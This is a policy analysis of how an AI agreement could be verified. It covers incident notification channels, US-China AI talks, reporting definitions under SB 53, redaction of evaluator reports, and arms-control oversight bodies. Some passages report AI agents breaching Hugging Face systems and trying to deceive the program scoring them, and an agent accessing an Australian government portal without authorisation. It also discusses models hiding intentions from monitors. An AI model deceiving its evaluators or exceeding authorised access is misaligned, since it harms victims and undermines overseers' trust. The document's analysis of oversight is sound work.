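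Most of these messages passed through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up, one in each capital. The centres first carried notices of missile launches, and later treaties added other notifications. The 1987 agreement also lets either side send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The centres handle routine messages between the governments, and the leaders' hotline is used for crises.

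The two countries created that hotline, a teleprinter link, in June 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate.

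The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to warn each other of nuclear incidents until 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless.

A message can fail because it does not reach the right people or because the recipient refuses to talk. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI agreement should therefore specify who must receive a warning and how soon that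 person must reply.

### A sample declaration and notification

In the US-China example, the two messages might look like this. The declaration covers one site, and all the entries are invented.

| Field | Half-yearly declaration | Notification of a large run |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Site 14, position on 1 July 2027 | Run 3 of 2027, at Site 14 |
| Operator | Name and address | Name, and any other company that will train the model |
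| Chips | 50,000, with serial numbers attached | 50,000 |
| Changes or history | 6,000 chips arrived and 1,000 left since 1 January | No earlier training; the run starts from random weights |
| Computing | 2.7 × 10^26 operations performed, with every job above 10^24 listed | 1.2 × 10^26 operations expected |
| Dates | 1 January to 30 June | Starts 1 September, ends about 9 November |
| Due | 31 July | 18 August, 14 days before the start |
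| Follow-up | Any chip move, within seven days | A 10% change in expected computing, or the end of the run, within five days |
| Answer from the secretariat | Receipt within a day, questions within 30 days | Receipt within a day, questions before the start |

The state would have ten days to answer a question about its declaration and three days to answer a question about a notification. A receipt would confirm only that the message had arrived, so that a state could not later claim that the secretariat had approved a run by acknowledging the message.

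Developers don't always know how large a run will become. A laboratory might plan to stop at 7 × 10^25 operations but continue because the model is still improving. The agreement could require a notification when any run reaches 8 × 10^25. At this cluster's speed, that would give about 12 days' warning before the run passed 10^26.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US presidents agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. In September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as saying that they then wanted to discuss protocols so that both could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state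 hackers.

The two governments each published an account of the summit that followed. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that will next meet "by November 2026". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The passages on the dialogue and the incident channel are otherwise almost identical.

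The two governments also disagree slightly about the name. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. If a later agreement used the term without defining it, a party could argue that an ordinary model was not "super" enough to be covered.

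Neither passage mentions verification, inspection or data exchanges. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no start date for the channel. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

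Some of the November statements went further, but not in writing. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

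The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", which is more than Xi had asked for, according to the Chinese account. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent described the understanding on military AI in two ways in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second. Without a written text, neither government could show which rule the other had accepted.

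So far the channel resembles the 1963 hotline more than the 1987 centres. An essay from the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. That seems to describe the situation after Shenzhen.

### Connecting the channel to verification

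Neither government can use the incident channel to demand anything, so it is not a verification right. The sender decides whether to report an event and what to say about it. If Washington hears nothing from Beijing, it can't tell whether there has been no incident, Beijing hasn't noticed one, or Beijing has decided not to report it.

Four duties would connect the channel to verification:

1. Each state must report every event on an agreed list.
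2. Each state may ask about an event it can't explain, and the other must give a first reply within 24 hours and a full one within ten days.
3. Once either side sends a warning or a question, the operators concerned must stop deleting records.
4. If the full reply is inadequate, the secretariat may examine those records and, if necessary, visit the site.

The second duty is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on the other side volunteering bad news. The fourth is the hardest to agree on, since someone has to judge whether a reply is adequate.

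There is a reasonable case for keeping warnings separate from inspections. If every warning could lead to an inspection, officials would hesitate to send one. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries regularly exchange information on AI risks outside any negotiation, and consider red lines only after they have rebuilt some trust.

A rule that protects prompt reporting would address much of this concern. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI agreement could similarly provide that a prompt and honest warning doesn't count as a breach and can't by itself start an inspection. Late or false warnings would not be protected. This would encourage governments to report accidents, but one that had deliberately broken the agreement would still have little reason to report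 itself.

### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The definition affects which events must be reported. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53.

That law requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers:

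- death or injury that results from someone stealing or altering a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

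The first three don't fit, because the breach caused no known deaths or injuries and no harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth comes closer, since the agents tried to deceive the program they thought was scoring them. The law exempts deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it, which is slightly narrower than the exemption for all evaluations that Goyal and colleagues describe. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so a regulator could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but it would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

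The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models would fit the case better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, even if no one was hurt. But the code is voluntary, and five days is too long for a warning between governments that might mistake an accident for an attack.

For the US-China example, a definition modelled on the 1971 agreement might read: "An incident is any event in which an AI system under one party's jurisdiction acts without authorisation on computers in the other party's territory, or is likely to do so, whether or not it has caused harm and whether or not a test was under way." The parties could add the theft of model weights by a criminal group, which would threaten both of them. Market crashes are better left out because finding their cause takes too long. US regulators took almost five months to publish their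 account of the brief stock market crash of May 2010.

Even under this definition, the Hugging Face breach might not have required a message to Beijing, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies. But if Chinese developers could have downloaded the Hugging Face code that one agent altered, the definition would have required a warning. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia would have wanted a warning, but a bilateral agreement would not entitle it to one.

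A good definition also doesn't help if the government that must send the warning doesn't know about the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier, so Beijing could have read about it before OpenAI could tell anyone whose agents were responsible. A report under SB 53 would then have gone to California, not to the federal officials at the American end of the channel. Washington would need a national law that makes developers report to those officials within hours.

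Bessent has said OpenAI's management is responsible for the breach. That may be right about liability, but it wouldn't reassure a foreign government whose networks were under attack. The agreement should make the state responsible for giving the warning, whoever is at fault.

### Early warning, false alarms and secrets

A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. This risk is the best argument for sending warnings early, before the sender has established what happened, although early warnings are often wrong.

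Suppose American companies record 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are serious and affect China. If officials report 90% of those five and wrongly report 2% of the rest, China gets about 204 warnings, of which four or five are about serious events. If officials apply a stricter test and report 60% of the five and 0.1% of the rest, China gets about 13 warnings, of which three are about serious events, but it gets no warning of the other two.

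The two countries could avoid choosing a single standard by keeping two channels, as Washington and Moscow did. A risk-reduction centre would send doubtful cases as routine queries. The leaders' link would carry only events that the other side might, within hours, take for an attack. An official would still have to decide quickly which channel to use, often with poor information.

Warnings can also reveal secrets. The other side needs the network addresses an agent is using to block them, but it doesn't need to know which model it is or how the laboratory trained it. Disclosing the method of entry is riskier. If the agent found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the victim has to learn about the flaw to close it, and could then exploit it elsewhere. The sender could reduce this risk by telling the software's maker at the same time, so that all users get a fix.

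The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the warning, since a state could attack deliberately and then blame a runaway agent. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Logs might eventually show whether it was, but the Hugging Face investigators needed weeks to obtain most of the relevant transcripts.

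In the first hours, the sender's conduct would be better evidence than its logs. The sender could shut down the cluster running the agents and help the victim block them, much as the 1971 agreement requires the owner of a nuclear weapon to make it harmless. If the secretariat already had power meters at the site, it could confirm within minutes that the chips had stopped, but it could not rule out that the agents had left copies elsewhere.

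## Inspection reports, redactions and publication

Declarations and warnings come from the party under inspection. The inspectors' report comes from someone else, and the inspected party usually wants a say in it. Inspectors may hold four separate rights over a report:

1. to reach a conclusion without the inspected party's approval;
2. to record it, with the evidence;
3. to send that record to the parties to the agreement or to a regulator;
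4. to publish it.

An inspector can have one of these rights without the others. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can hide its intentions from the company's monitors. If the evaluator may send its report only to the company, the company can keep it secret. If the evaluator may publish the conclusion but not the evidence, the public cannot check the claim.

### How treaties handle the report

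Under New START, inspectors wrote a factual report of what they had seen and counted on each visit, which their leader and a member of the host's escort both signed. The inspecting government then decided whether the host was complying with the treaty, using these reports along with satellites and other sources. In early 2023, for example, the US State Department told Congress that it couldn't certify Russia's compliance, partly because Russia had refused to let inspections resume.

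Both governments could publish overall totals and data on their own weapons. They needed agreement in the treaty's joint commission to publish anything else they had learned through the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have ten days after a routine inspection to write a report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. They must also describe how well the state cooperated. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations, and the state's written comments go into an annex. The full report must reach the Director-General within 30 days.

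After a challenge inspection, the inspected state sees a draft within 20 days. It may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the secretariat, and it may propose other changes. The secretariat adopts these where possible, but at its own discretion. Since no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute. The secretariat may publish general information on how the convention is working, but it normally needs a state's consent to publish anything about that state.

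In both treaties, the inspected state can add to the report or ask for changes, but it can't unilaterally delete a finding. The AI contracts of 2026 largely reverse these roles, with the company removing text and the evaluator commenting on the removal. Publication also matters more in AI, because a treaty report goes to governments that can act on it, whereas an evaluator under a private contract may have no audience except the company and the public.

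### The October negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

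Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

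Both replies are consistent with close company control over what evaluators publish. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a laboratory is confidential, so such a clause gives the company something close to a veto, even if it never asks to approve the whole text.

Anthropic announced firmer terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. UA.News reports that these can cover model architecture, among other things. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's terms with Apollo, which thezvi quotes, let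 OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

| Arrangement | What the inspected side may do to the report | What the public may read |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Sign it and record clarifications | Overall totals; other shared data only if both governments agree |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Propose changes, which the secretariat may reject | General information, and more if the state consents |
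| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Require redactions in defined categories | METR's findings, and its objections to redactions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio | Approve or refuse publication | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Request removal of confidential information | Two reports, with an account of how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Keep results on internal-only models from the public | Results on other models |

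Fixed categories for redactions are easier to enforce than a test of motive, because an outsider can judge whether a passage describes a model's architecture but can rarely prove why a company wanted it removed. Since the same fact can be both a trade secret and unfavorable to the company, Apollo's right to explain how redactions weaken its report is valuable. If OpenAI removed the only evidence for a conclusion, Apollo could at least tell readers that they would have to trust Apollo on that point.

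Some changes to a report are not visible to readers. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. For its risk report on four companies earlier in 2026, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But it acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

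### When staff say something the records don't show

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", a term also used for the unrelated signed statements that chips produce.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test before giving its own staff access to a model. Apollo can check the evaluation logs for the test. If it finds proof there that the test was skipped, it doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation, but otherwise it has to ask for it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

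The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. But the company learns what its staff have been saying, and if only three people knew about the skipped test, it can easily guess who talked. When the company refuses, readers also can't tell whether the engineer was wrong or the company was embarrassed. Apollo could protect its sources somewhat by submitting statements in batches, mixing those from interviews with others drawn from documents. A contract could also require OpenAI to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" within ten days, with a reason.

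### What readers could check in METR's November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of an assessment can remain after redaction. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR used internal benchmark scores, training data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

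METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic says the project was separate from its embedded-evaluator scheme, so the case doesn't show how the narrower redaction categories announced in October would work. Figures on training efficiency, for instance, might not count as "model architecture".

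Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

| METR's finding | What a reader could examine | What a reader had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend, its margin of error and the effect of other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
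| AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% | METR's outline of the reasons, and staff's opinions of their own productivity | Some of the evidence for and against other causes |
| Nothing METR saw would prevent further progress in the next 12 months | METR's warning that its view changed several times | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The first finding is the easiest for outsiders to question. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about the difficulty of tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

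A reader can also question the baseline. If a score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 20 in the later one, the rate of progress doubled. But if the earlier rate would have been 13 without an unusually slow patch, the real speed-up was about 1.5 times. METR listed Anthropic's possibly unusual slowness before late 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high.

thezvi argues that the rise could be explained as a single jump if you looked only at public models, but not once you include Anthropic's unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Nobody outside Anthropic can run these models to confirm their scores. METR neither requested nor received access to them, so it also relied on Anthropic's figures.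 Publishing the full report would not have changed that.

The finding about bottlenecks matters most for the future and was the hardest to check. If Anthropic were about to run short of data or computing power for experiments, its progress might slow no matter how much AI helped. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck but warned that it could have missed one. A specialist at another laboratory might have recognised one in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

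### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

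The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but "not yet" sounds reassuring. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

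Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed the problem, because a doubt had been left out with no blacked-out passage to mark it. Reviewers therefore need to see both versions. Anthropic also gave METR both versions of its first sabotage report (METR, 2025). Reviewers also need the right to say publicly that a summary is misleading, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Secrecy and disclosure

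Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

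The second reason is a serious one, because publishing a training method that doubles the pace of research could double the pace at several companies at once. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Both reasons favoured the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic would have released if it had cared only about safety.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for disclosure. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety claims, because companies seldom make claims precise enough to test and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Investors know roughly what it means when a financial auditor says that accounts meet a standard, but an AI evaluator who says a risk is low is giving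 an opinion, and other experts need the evidence to judge whether they agree.

METR's case supports her argument. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and it acknowledged that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also said that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep methods from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a regulator with secure facilities. The third right, to send a report to someone who can act on it, would help most here. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have described do not give evaluators a general right to send an unredacted report to a public authority. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. With a standing right, authorities would receive every report on time instead of perhaps getting one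 by subpoena after a political fight.

A regulator would need to protect the information it received, because companies would soon stop cooperating if it circulated full reports by email. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing.

Evaluators can also publish less exact evidence. They could give a range for research computing instead of an exact figure, then release the figure after 18 months. If the pace of progress has doubled, rivals will overtake a secret method sooner, so it should not need to stay secret as long.

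### Letting an independent reviewer settle disputes

METR has the right to contest redactions in public, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. An evaluator may therefore be unable to argue its case publicly in the disputes that matter most. One proposed remedy is to let an independent reviewer read the disputed passage and decide whether it should stay redacted.

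EU competition law has a similar procedure. When the European Commission wants to publish a decision and a company claims that parts of it are business secrets, a hearing officer independent of the investigators can rule on the claim. The Commission has to wait before publishing so that the company can go to court.

For an AI evaluation, the procedure might be:

1. The company marks each passage it wants removed and gives a category and a reason.
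2. The evaluator accepts the redaction or explains why readers need the passage.
3. If they can't agree, each proposes a replacement text, and the reviewer chooses one within ten working days.
4. The evaluator publishes the undisputed parts without waiting.
5. A regulator receives the full text whatever the reviewer decides.

If the reviewer must choose between the company's text and the evaluator's, both sides are discouraged from taking extreme positions. For example, a company that insists on removing a whole page is likely to lose to an evaluator who offers a vague but informative sentence.

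The main difficulty with redactions is finding someone able to review them. To judge whether a paragraph would help a competitor, the reviewer has to know roughly what competitors already know, and most people with that knowledge work for a competitor or hope to. A panel of retired researchers, paid from a levy on all developers, might be the best available choice. Reviewers would probably lean towards secrecy, since they can release a withheld passage later but can't take back a published one. Requiring the company to justify each redaction again after a year would partly correct for this.

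In the US-China example, the reviewer would have to decide what each government may read about the other's laboratories. Neither government would let an outsider release what it regards as a military secret. The reviewer could instead rule only on whether a withheld passage is relevant to compliance. If it is, the inspected state would have to show the same fact in another way, or the secretariat would record the question as unresolved.

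## How joint oversight bodies have been built

If inspectors record a question as unresolved, someone has to decide what happens next. Arms-control agreements usually give that job to a joint oversight body, a commission or council in which the parties' representatives sit. Such a body may have any of four powers:

1. to interpret the text where the parties read it differently;
2. to amend technical procedures without a new treaty;
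3. to order an inspection or block one;
4. to find that a party has broken the agreement.

The table compares five bodies. The INF Treaty is the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the OPCW runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

| Body | Members and votes | Interpretation | Technical changes | Access | Breach |
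|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission | Two; both must agree | Only if both agree | Yes, if they leave substantive rights alone | No power | Only if the accused agrees |
| INF Special Verification Commission | The United States and the Soviet Union, later its successors; all must agree | Only if all agree | Yes | No power | Only if the accused agrees |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41; 28 votes on matters of substance | Considers disputes, under the authority of the full membership | Recommends changes | 31 votes can block a challenge inspection | Yes, but it can only recommend penalties |
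| IAEA Board of Governors | 35; usually a simple majority of votes cast | Shares the task with arbitrators | Yes, but a state may have to accept them | Can call on a state to admit inspectors | Yes, and it reports the breach to the UN Security Council |
| Iran deal's Joint Commission | Eight; consensus | By consensus | By consensus | Five votes can advise on what Iran must do | Only by consensus, which includes the accused |

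### Commissions of two

Each side has a veto in a two-party commission. New START's commission could change the treaty's Protocol, which contains the detailed procedures, but not substantive rights or obligations, which required ratification to change, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010). *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, presents this limit as protecting the Senate's right to approve treaties.

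Within that limit, the commission was useful. Each year it had to decide how much telemetry (the data a missile transmits in flight) the two countries would exchange. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the amount for that year at one launch each. An earlier treaty's commission had agreed how to confirm the size of submarine missiles' first stages and had allowed diplomats to meet inspectors at the airport. Without a commission, small matters like these might have needed a treaty amendment.

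Disputes over interpretation were harder to resolve. The United States said it had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and that they therefore did not count towards the treaty's limits. From 2018 Russia objected publicly that it could not confirm the conversions were irreversible. The commission could discuss the objection for as long as both sides wished, but neither side could outvote the other and no third party could rule on it.

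The INF commission had much the same powers. The parties "shall meet" if either one asks, to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements, according to the treaty text quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016). The commission also handled practical matters well. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed seven agreements that the commission had drafted.

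According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The treaty's Special Verification Commission was then the main formal place to raise a suspicion, but *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that it did not meet between 2003 and November 2016. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It could have demanded a commission meeting that year, so the treaty's design does not explain the delay. Russia denied the accusation, and the commission had no way to decide who was right. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

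### Councils that vote

A larger body can reach a decision even if the accused party objects. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, *The Organization* divides the Executive Council's 41 seats by region: nine each for Africa and Asia, five for Eastern Europe, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, ten for Western and other states, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within each region, some seats go as a rule to the countries with the largest chemical industries. Members serve two years.

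The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to make a substantive decision. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The Council has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, but it votes when consensus fails. In July 2020, after investigators attributed chemical attacks to Syria's air force, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, three voted against and nine abstained, so the decision would have failed with two fewer votes in favour.

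Syria did not comply. The Council can refer a case to the full membership, and in grave and urgent cases it must take it directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Council, the first such penalty in the convention's history. The suspension did not make Syria hand anything over.

The IAEA's Board usually decides by a simple majority of those voting for or against, so abstentions don't count. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding would have failed under the OPCW Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes on a board of 35. A simple majority rule lets a body act when many members abstain, but it also makes it easier for the accused to dismiss a finding that just over half the members supported.

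The Board can also call on a state to take urgent action, including admitting inspectors, even while the two dispute their legal obligations. It did this with North Korea in February 1993. When North Korea still refused, the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which in May only called on North Korea to comply.

Technical changes can run into the same difficulty. In 1992 the IAEA's Board decided that states should report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The older rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the change in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA replied that a state can't do that alone, but it couldn't make Iran provide the design information.

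### The Iran deal's Joint Commission

According to *Annex IV* of the Iran nuclear deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the Joint Commission's eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated it. It met every quarter, and within a week if a member asked. It decided by consensus except on access disputes, so Iran could veto other decisions about itself.

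It also had to approve some of Iran's plans in advance, which the other four bodies did not do for their members. Iran needed its approval to build certain shielded laboratories larger than six cubic metres, or to move a new centrifuge design from computer modelling to a working prototype. One of these decisions required members to judge whether Iranian reactor fuel could be "readily reconverted" into a form suitable for enrichment. The negotiators left that phrase for a working group to turn into objective technical criteria within a year.

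The Commission could also interpret the deal. In January 2016 it agreed that some enriched uranium in waste did not count towards Iran's limit of 300 kilograms, because Iran could not recover it. This technical ruling was reasonable, but the Commission's work was confidential by default, and the ruling became public only in December, after critics had accused the participants of granting secret exemptions. New START's rule was better in this respect because its commission's written agreements were normally not confidential, although its discussions were.

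### Twelve hours to block a challenge inspection

An access dispute needs a deadline, or a state can win it by talking. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection proceeds unless the Executive Council stops it. The sequence is as follows:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time.
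2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to block it, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
4. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry.
5. After the inspection, the Council reviews the report and decides whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

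Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 must agree to block it, so the inspection goes ahead if nine members vote against blocking, abstain or can't get instructions from their capitals in time. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 30 of 51 council members would instead have to approve an inspection, so 22 could stop it by not voting for it.

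The convention's rule makes it very unlikely that the accused state's allies on the Council can protect it. No known case has tested the 12-hour window.

### The Iran deal's 24 days

The Iran deal's access procedure covered sites that Iran had not declared to the IAEA. The steps below follow the text of the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016).

1. The IAEA told Iran why it was concerned about a site and asked for an explanation. This step had no deadline.
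2. If the answer was inadequate, the IAEA requested access in writing and gave its reasons. The 24 days started here.
3. The two had 14 days to agree on terms. Iran could propose another way to settle the concern, which the IAEA had to consider promptly.
4. If they failed, the Joint Commission's members had up to seven days to consult. Without an agreement between Iran and the IAEA, five of the eight could advise on what Iran had to do.
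5. Iran then had three days to do it.

The negotiators set the threshold at five votes so that the three European states, the EU and the United States could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the other four were one vote short and would have needed the vote of Russia, China or Iran itself. The negotiators had fixed the number of votes required and had made no provision for a member leaving.

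The text of the procedure does not exempt military sites, though it says that requests must not aim to interfere with military activities. Alterman, writing for the Israeli institute INSS, overstates this restriction in saying that the procedure denied inspectors all access to sites that Iran called military. A more serious weakness, which the Carnegie Endowment points out, is that the Commission could only "advise" on the "necessary means". Iran was supposed to follow that advice within three days, but if it refused, the other participants had to start a separate dispute procedure.

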